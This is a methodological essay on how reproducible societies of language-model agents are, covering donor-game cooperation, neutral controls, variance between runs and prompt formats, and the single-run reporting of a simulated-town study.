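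*Laboratory Selection Quickly Erases Historical Differentiation* estimates the components in each generation for populations founded from different wild sources. The founding groups differed clearly in the sixth generation, when females from Groningen did better on every life-history trait, but laboratory selection soon removed such differences. A donor-game researcher could also calculate the founders' share in every generation. A drop in that share, say from 80% to 40% between generations two and ten, would suggest that the founders' influence fades, and a steady share would suggest that it lasts.

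Restarting a single history from different points can show when an outcome became likely. Richard Lenski's laboratory has kept twelve populations of *E. coli* evolving since 1988, all descended from the same ancestor. Their growth medium contains citrate, which the bacteria normally can't use when oxygen is present. In one population, a variant that could use it appeared after about 31,000 generations. Blount and colleagues note that none of the other eleven had produced one after more than 65,000 generations.

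The ability to use citrate might have come from a very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier changes in that population might have made it possible. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested this by reviving frozen samples from different generations and letting them evolve again. They found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells descended from the ancestor, and none among 9 trillion cells from 60 samples of the first 15,000 generations. Samples from later generations produced them significantly more often. Some change by about generation 20,000 had therefore raised the odds, more than 10,000 generations before the trait appeared.

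The decisive change in a donor-game society could likewise come well before donations rise. Newcomers in generation three might adopt a rule that lets donations recover when they are low, but the benefit might not show until generation seven. Restarting the simulation from different generations would trace the change to generation three, whereas someone relying on plots of donation rates would date it too late.

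Another set of replays from Lenski's experiment shows that a founder's current fitness can be a poor guide to how fit its descendants will become. In one population, two lineages coexisted at generation 500, and the one that was fitter then later died out. Researchers took two samples from each lineage, started ten populations from every sample, and let them evolve for 883 generations. The populations descended from the lineage that had originally survived tended to end up fitter, because their ancestors had more room to improve.

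The threshold hypothesis assumes that the first generation's donation rate is the feature that matters. But a society that donates 47% under flexible rules might have better prospects than one that donates 53% under rigid rules. Restarted runs can reveal such differences because they let researchers compare founding generations directly, without assuming which features matter.

The bacterial experiments involve much larger populations and far more faithful copying than the donor game, so their percentages are a poor guide to language models. One of their general findings may still apply. Blount and colleagues conclude that replicate populations are usually more alike in overall fitness than in the traits and genes behind it. They also find that outcomes diverge more when founders have more distant histories. Claude's founding generations all come from the same model and prompt, so large,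 lasting founder effects would be somewhat surprising.

### Exchanging founders and advice

Restarts can show that founders matter without showing how they influence later generations. In the donor game, newcomers read advice from the six survivors and, because the survivors keep playing, also have to respond to their gifts. The advice and the gifts normally come from the same strategies.

Researchers could test how early differences persist by exchanging advice between runs. They could save a generous society and a stingy one after generation five, then restart each twice, once with its own survivors' advice and once with the other society's. The original survivors would keep playing in both restarts. If the final donation rate follows the advice, early differences persist mainly through what newcomers read, but if it follows the survivors, they persist mainly through play.

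The comparison needs many restarts of each kind and several pairs of societies. It also needs a control for the exchange, since unfamiliar advice may disrupt a society regardless of what it recommends. Exchanging advice between two equally generous societies would show the size of that disruption.

A different experiment would exchange whole sets of founders between models, to separate the effect of the founders from the effect of the model. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* describes a suitable design. The experiment combined four natural strains of *E. coli* (the deep history) with four recent genetic backgrounds (the shallow history). Three populations of each of the sixteen combinations evolved in each of four environments, making 192 populations. Because every strain appears with every recent background, the effects of strain and background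 can be estimated separately.

In the donor game, the model would correspond to the strain and the opening strategies to the recent background. GPT-4o agents could begin with strategies that Claude wrote, and Claude agents with strategies that GPT-4o wrote. If GPT-4o societies stayed generous after starting with Claude's strategies, their decline in the original experiment would have depended on their opening strategies. If they still declined, and Claude societies recovered after starting with GPT-4o's strategies, the model would matter more than the opening strategies.

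### Removing selection

These designs test whether a society's starting point matters, but none shows what drives how it changes afterwards. Vallinder and Hughes could not rule out mutation bias as the explanation for Claude's rise in cooperation. A neutral control addresses this by keeping copying and mutation but removing selection.

Pilgrim and colleagues included a neutral condition in their arithmetic market experiment. One version of the market fined agents for wrong answers, and another charged them for every token they produced. In both, the program replaced each bankrupt agent with a rewritten copy of one of the five most profitable agents. In the neutral condition, the program removed two agents at random each round and copied randomly chosen ones. Each condition had ten runs, and each run counted as one observation.

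Without selection, accuracy rose from 38% to 67% (*p* = 0.039, or 0.117 after correction for the study's twelve tests). With only ten runs, the corrected result is weak evidence against a bias, and Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule one out.

The neutral condition changes how the other results look, as the next table shows.

| Condition | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 25 | Change from round 1 | Difference from neutral in round 25 |
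|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | +57 points | +27 points |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | −27 points | −57 points |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | +29 points | none |

Measured against the neutral condition, the charges had twice as large an effect as the fines, and both effects remained significant after correction (*p* = 0.041 for fines and 0.005 for charges). Without this control, the fines would seem to have had about twice as large an effect as the charges. Answers also grew longer in the market with fines, but they were not significantly longer than those in the neutral condition, so selection may not have caused the increase.

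The control is imperfect because it replaced two agents per round, while the market with fines replaced an average of only 0.74. Agents in the neutral condition had therefore gone through more rewriting, so 67% may overstate the effect that rewriting alone would have had in the market with fines.

Lineage survival also has to be compared with a neutral baseline. Of the 20 founding lines in each run, an average of 6.7 survived without selection, 5.1 under fines and 1.3 under token charges. The largest line made up 32% of the final population without selection, 47% under fines and 93% under token charges. Because drift alone eliminated two-thirds of the founding lines, a researcher who saw that many disappear from a donor-game run could not infer that selection had removed them.

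The donor game could have a similar control, with the program choosing the six survivors at random. The prompt would also have to omit or shuffle the survivors' scores. Otherwise newcomers could use the scores to favour the most successful strategies, which would reintroduce selection.

Comparing this control with the usual rules would help to explain both Claude's average rise and the differences between its runs.

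| With the usual selection | With random survivors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Donations rise | Donations rise as much | Newcomers write more generous strategies whatever survives |
| Donations rise | Donations stay level | Selection favours generous agents |
| Runs split into generous and stingy | Runs split in the same way | Newcomers' responses to the advice enlarge early differences |
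| Runs split into generous and stingy | Runs stay close together | Selection enlarges early differences |

The usual evolutionary account of a threshold predicts the last row, because random survival removes the selection that pushes societies away from the break-even point. Combining the control with set starts would be an even sharper test, because it would show whether high and low starts lead to different endings only when selection operates.

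If newcomers in the donor game became more generous without selection, the cause could be Claude's tendency to revise numbers upwards, or the newcomers' reasoning that generosity would help them reach the goal. The second is possible because newcomers are given the rules and the goal, and they reason about a good strategy before writing one. In the arithmetic market, the model that rewrote the instructions had no information about fines, charges or bankruptcy, so it could not tailor the instructions to what the market rewarded. Asking Claude to rewrite the same donor-game strategies without describing the game or its goal would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the numbers still rose, the tendency to revise upwards would be the better explanation.

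## How reproducible societies of language-model agents have proved

The number of runs a study needs depends on how much its runs differ, and several recent studies give some idea of how much they differ in societies of language-model agents. In most of these societies, the same agents interact throughout, with no generations, no selection and no newcomers reading advice. The results therefore show how chance affects a fixed set of agents, but not whether handovers between generations would increase or reduce its effects.

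### Ten runs of one world

In *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) ran one simulated social network ten times from identical starting conditions. Its fifty agents used the open model Qwen3.5-122B. Each had a fixed character description and a memory it wrote itself, and could post publicly, send private messages or join group chats. The agents had no task or payoffs, and none were replaced. The runs differed only because the model sampled different words, which also changed the timing of the agents' turns.

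In all ten worlds, agents contacted many others at first, then most pairs fell silent and a few kept talking. Alisch and colleagues classed 32 of 37 measures of the network and the agents' behaviour as stable.

Their criterion is loose, because a measure passes if its standard deviation between worlds is less than 0.71 times its average. Suppose ten donor-game runs ended with six societies giving 80% and four giving 20%. The average would be 56% and the standard deviation 31 points, a ratio of 0.55, so the donation rate would count as stable even though cooperation had failed in four of the ten societies.

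World-level averages for the 31 plotted measures varied much less between worlds than the criterion allows, with a median ratio of spread to average of 0.17 and a maximum of 0.46. For example, agents returned an average of 82% of private-message contacts, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between worlds. The five measures that failed, including the tendency to connect with agents from the same region, all had averages near zero, which makes the ratio large even when the spread is small.

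Who talked to whom varied far more from world to world. On average, 81 pairs of agents per world stayed in contact for at least seven hours in a row. Across the ten worlds, 544 different pairs did this at least once, and 370 of them did it in only one world.

Some pairs did keep re-forming, and Alisch and colleagues compared the number of these pairs with two estimates of what chance would produce. The simpler estimate treats all 1,225 possible pairs as equally likely. The stricter one keeps each agent's number of lasting partners but shuffles who those partners are, because two sociable agents often pair up by chance.

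| Worlds in which a pair lasted | Pairs observed | Expected if all pairs are equally likely | Expected given each agent's number of partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 174 | 168 | 189 |
| At least 3 | 56 | 30 | 53 |
| At least 4 | 23 | 3.5 | 12 |
| At least 5 | 6 | 0.3 | 2.2 |

Pairs that lasted in four or more worlds were about twice as common as the stricter level predicts, so some agents do seem to suit each other. But this excess appeared only with the original model and characters. In ten worlds that ran on Meta's Llama 4 Scout, no pair lasted in four or more, although chance alone would have produced about two. Three other collections of characters, with five worlds each, showed no excess either, but five worlds are too few to rule one out. The researchers could not detect the original excess when they drew random sets of five from the first ten worlds.

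The Llama 4 Scout results also show the danger of relying on one run. In the original worlds, pairs whose first exchanges expressed similar and unusually strong emotions became lasting pairs at 1.29 times the usual rate. The figure for the first Llama world was 1.39, which on its own would have looked like a successful replication, but the next nine worlds averaged about 1.00. The number of lasting pairs also varied threefold between Llama worlds with the same set-up, from 31 to 97.

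History can shape individual agents even when runs produce similar averages. Alisch and colleagues saved the final state of another world and restarted it after swapping two agents' memories and conversations. In a control restart without the swap, one of these agents sent 53 directed messages in a day, all to its usual partner. With the other agent's history, it sent 1,148, over a third of them to that agent's former partners. This was a single swap, but it suggests that accumulated history can change an agent's behavior even when its character description stays the same. World-level averages can still repeat if different agents end up in similar roles.

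### Strong defaults

Runs may also have similar outcomes because a language model has strong defaults. Outcomes vary most when the model is equally likely to make either of two choices. If twelve founders are each generous with a probability of 90% instead of 50%, the standard deviation of the generous share between societies falls from 14 percentage points to 9, and at 99% it falls to 3.

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model choose its default more often. A model that chooses one of two words 80% of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose it 91% of the time at 0.6, the temperature Alisch and colleagues used.

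In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) compared model agents with people who had played the same repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game without generations. About 600 players occupied either a lattice, where everyone had about four neighbours, or an uneven network, where players had between 2 and 16. In some versions the connections were reshuffled every round. The researchers tested nine open models on the lattice. For the rest of the study they used a version of Llama 4, whose average cooperation came closest to the human data.

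The table shows how often individuals cooperated, and the standard deviation between individuals.

| Network | People, average | People, standard deviation | Agents, average | Agents, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 36.8% | 17.0 points | 29.1% | 6.9 points |
| Uneven | 40.5% | 15.8 points | 31.4% | 14.8 points |
| Lattice, reshuffled | 29.2% | 20.9 points | 23.8% | 4.7 points |
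| Uneven, reshuffled | 32.2% | 20.9 points | 36.1% | 8.9 points |

On the lattice, the agents' cooperation rates varied barely more than chance would produce. If every player cooperated at random 29% of the time, their rates over 50 rounds would have a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points. The difference in variation between agents and people nearly disappears on the uneven network, perhaps because agents there have very different numbers of neighbours.

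This variation between individuals in one population is linked to how much whole populations differ from run to run, but does not directly measure it. If researchers drew groups of twelve at random from the lattice players, the groups' average cooperation rates would have a standard deviation of about 4.9 points for people and 2.0 for agents.

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues simulated the game 20 times to see how agents responded to their neighbours' cooperation, and the responses were consistent. The main plots of cooperation over time, however, come from one run per condition. With 600 agents, much of the random variation would average out, so the consistent responses are weaker evidence about societies of twelve.

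They suggest that training models to be helpful assistants may narrow the range of behaviour. Related work describes "mode collapse", in which a trained model concentrates on a few highly probable responses. If that is why runs agree, anything that changes the model's default behaviour will change every run at once. The prompts in this study told agents that their neighbours were human, and the researchers report that this substantially affected behaviour.

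### Prose, bullet points and tables

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured how much such small changes can alter a result. Extending their earlier position paper on persona formats, they again had two copies of a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 30 times per condition. The simulation had no generations. They gave each player a persona with instructions to maximise its long-term payoff, look for patterns to exploit and stay competitive.

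Two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2% of the time when the persona was written in prose, about 97% when it was a table, and 23.0% when it was a bulleted list. The list differs slightly in wording from the prose but uses almost exactly the same phrases as the table, so for GPT-5.2 the layout must have made most of the difference.

Ye and colleagues also had each model play against four fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat and always defecting, to see what interaction contributed. They compared the average size of the format's effect in those games with its average size when two copies of the model played each other. All figures are changes in the cooperation rate, in percentage points, regardless of direction.

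| Model | Prose to list, fixed opponents | Prose to list, two copies | Prose to table, fixed opponents | Prose to table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Interaction amplified the effect of changing prose to a list for three model families and damped it for the fourth. When the prose was changed to a table instead, interaction damped the effect for GPT-5.2 and Claude and amplified it only for Gemini, while DeepSeek's small difference was within the margin of error. Whether interaction amplifies a formatting effect therefore does not depend on the model alone.

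A threshold could produce this pattern. If two players reward cooperation and punish defection, they may end up cooperating almost always or almost never. A change in format would then have a very large effect if it pushed them across the boundary between these outcomes, and almost none otherwise. Part of the amplification may simply arise because both players received the new format when two copies played each other, whereas only one did in the games against fixed strategies. Changing the format for only one of the two copies would separate these explanations.

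The format also changed how much runs varied. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's drop of 75.2 points runs from 62.0 to 88.3, which implies that the drop had a standard deviation of about 35 points across matched pairs of runs. The prose runs can account for only some of this variation, because rates that average 98.2% and cannot exceed 100% have a standard deviation of at most about 14 points. The list runs must therefore have had a standard deviation of at least 20 points. A researcher who ran a pilot with the prose persona would have seen nearly identical games and concluded that a few runs were enough.

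Other changes had smaller effects. Describing the game in terms of morality or risk, instead of the usual game-theory language, changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by up to 19.3 points, while the largest differences for the other models were between 3 and 9 points. Changing how the history of play was laid out changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by at most 6.2 points and had no statistically significant effect on the other models' cooperation.

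### Who replies to whom

The second experiment in *The Butterfly Effect* simulated an echo chamber, in which people mostly engage with those who share their views. A hundred agents posted, replied and reposted for 15 rounds. Their opinions on AI regulation were fixed, so only their pattern of interaction could change. This experiment also had no generations.

When Ye and colleagues rewrote the profiles from bullet points to prose, GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time but the same target only 55.1% of the time. The 55.1% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two runs in the same format would agree. Some of the disagreement must come from ordinary sampling, just as the independent groups in Music Lab differed even without social influence. The figure also counts two agents that both chose no target as disagreeing.

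The effect on the network is clearer because it is based on averages over 30 pairs of runs. An index of segregation is 1 if agents engage only with their own side and 0 if they mix at random. With prose profiles, it was 0.194 lower for GPT-5.2 and 0.035 lower for Gemini, but did not change significantly for Claude or DeepSeek. The share of interactions within the same side fell by 5 points for GPT-5.2 and 2 for Gemini, but rose by 1 for Claude and 7 for DeepSeek. A researcher who tested only one model could therefore have concluded either that prose profiles weaken echo chambers or that they strengthen them, depending on the model.

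In their position paper, Ye and colleagues built three networks that differed slightly in how often links connected like-minded agents. With GPT-5.2, the networks ended with segregation indices of 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287. The starting conditions clearly mattered, but this is not path dependence, because the links stayed the same for all 15 rounds and the difference between the networks affected every round.

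### Variation between runs and between set-ups

Runs of the same set-up differ by chance. Nearly identical set-ups can also differ because of a choice the researchers made, such as the layout of the persona. More runs average out the variation due to chance, but they don't remove the effect of such choices. Similarly, rerunning one strategy library cannot show how much libraries differ.

Ye and colleagues' 90 runs provide only three observations, one per persona format, for estimating how often GPT-5.2 cooperates across reasonable ways of writing the persona. The three rates average 73%, with a standard deviation of 43 points, so the 95% interval extends 107 points either side of the average and covers every possible rate. For DeepSeek, the standard deviation between formats is only 4 points, so the same design gives a much more precise estimate.

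In general, let σ_f be the standard deviation between formats and σ_r the standard deviation between runs of the same format. With *k* formats and *n* runs of each, the overall average has variance

σ_f²/*k* + σ_r²/(*kn*).

Adding runs to each format shrinks only the second part. The table assumes standard deviations of 15 points between formats and 20 between runs.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for a claim across formats |
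|---|---|---|
| 1 format, 5 runs | 5 | 17.5 points |
| 1 format, 30 runs | 30 | 15.4 points |
| 1 format, 1,000 runs | 1,000 | 15.0 points |
| 5 formats, 6 runs each | 30 | 7.6 points |
| 10 formats, 3 runs each | 30 | 6.0 points |
| 30 formats, 1 run each | 30 | 4.6 points |

Thirty runs spread over ten formats are far more informative for this claim than a thousand runs of one format. Running each format only once gives the smallest error, but a researcher then cannot tell how much of the spread comes from the format and how much from chance. Two or three runs per format are a reasonable compromise. The formula treats the formats as a random sample of those people might use, but researchers rarely choose formats at random.

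In their position paper, Ye and colleagues consider the objection that testing every design choice would be too expensive. They reply that exploratory studies need fewer checks and that researchers can concentrate on the choices most likely to affect their claim. Another possible reply, based on the table, is that a study already planning 30 runs can vary the wording at almost no extra cost.

Ye and colleagues distinguish changes that bear on the claim from changes that should not matter. Only sensitivity to the second kind counts against a result. The donor game's gift multiplier is of the first kind because the benefit of giving is part of the theory, so a result that held only for high multipliers would have a narrower scope. Whether newcomers read the survivors' advice as a list or a paragraph is of the second kind. If Claude's success depended on that format, the result would be hard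 to call a finding about cooperation.

### Repeating a study

The echo-chamber results did not hold in a second study by the same team, despite 30 runs per condition. In the position paper, Ye and colleagues doubled the number of posts each GPT-5.2 agent saw from 5 to 10, which raised the segregation index from 0.247 to 0.277 (*p* = 0.014). Raising the chance that an agent was active in a given round from 30% to 50% had no significant effect. In their later paper, the same increase in posts changed the index by only 0.001, while the same increase in activity raised it by 0.068 (95% interval 0.041 to 0.095).

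The feed result may have been a false positive, since the position paper did not correct for multiple tests. The activity result is harder to dismiss, because it appeared in all four models in the later paper. The earlier analysis did not match runs in pairs, which may have made it less sensitive. The code, or the commercial model behind the name GPT-5.2, may also have changed. A confidence interval calculated from either study's 30 runs would not reflect any of these possibilities.

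van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, had more success when they independently repeated a 2024 study in which language-model agents share a resource that they can exhaust. They reproduced its results "to a large degree", including its claims about the effect of model size. The same agents play throughout, so this too is evidence about a society without generations. The result is still encouraging for comparisons between models, which can hold up even when exact survival rates are uncertain.

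It is harder for studies to agree on a success rate. If the true success rate of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's donor-game societies is 60%, a second study with five runs has a 32% chance of finding that most fail. The two studies would then seem to contradict each other, although nothing had changed. If the second study used a newer model, any difference might also come from the model, so the study would need enough runs to estimate the new model's success rate separately.

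### Emergence World

*Emergence World* shows how run-to-run variation can be lost when an experiment is reported. Emergence AI's announcement describes a simulated town where agents talk, vote, earn energy to survive and can commit crimes such as theft and arson. The company set up five worlds of ten agents each, with the same roles, rules and starting conditions. Four worlds ran on a single model each and the fifth on a mixture. The announcement does not describe newcomers replacing agents that died, so these worlds do not appear to have generations.

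| World | Recorded crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | All ten agents were alive on day 16 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | Crime was still rising after 15 days |
| Mixed models | 352 | Seven agents died |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | The world ended after about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | All agents died within seven days |

Emergence AI says it ran each configuration "several times" and that the numbers varied between runs, but the broad behaviour of each world was consistent. The published figures come from one run that it calls representative. It says it does not present its observations as causal claims about the models.

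These qualifications did not reach all readers. In *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, written for Fortune, Angelo (2026) described the study as five simulations, one for each configuration, and did not mention repeats. The headline called Claude "the safest" and said that Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. Each figure comes from a single replicate, but readers could easily take the headline as a description of how the models generally behave.

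The company's statement may well be true, since the differences are so large that a few runs per model could establish many of them. But readers cannot check it, because the announcement describes only what the agents were able to do and how one run of each world unfolded. It does not give the number of runs, explain how the company chose the representative one, or report whether every Claude town was free of crime. If "several" means three and all three were crime-free, the true share of crime-free Claude towns could still be as low as 29%. The announcement links to a public code repository but does not indicate whether it contains the other runs. A table listing the number of crimes and survivors in each run would have provided most of the missing information.

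The missing runs matter most for the company's broadest claim, that agent societies hit tipping points where coordination "either emerges fully or collapses instantly". Testing whether outcomes fall into these two classes requires many runs of the same set-up. Five worlds with different models could show the same all-or-nothing pattern if each model had a single typical outcome and no tipping point.
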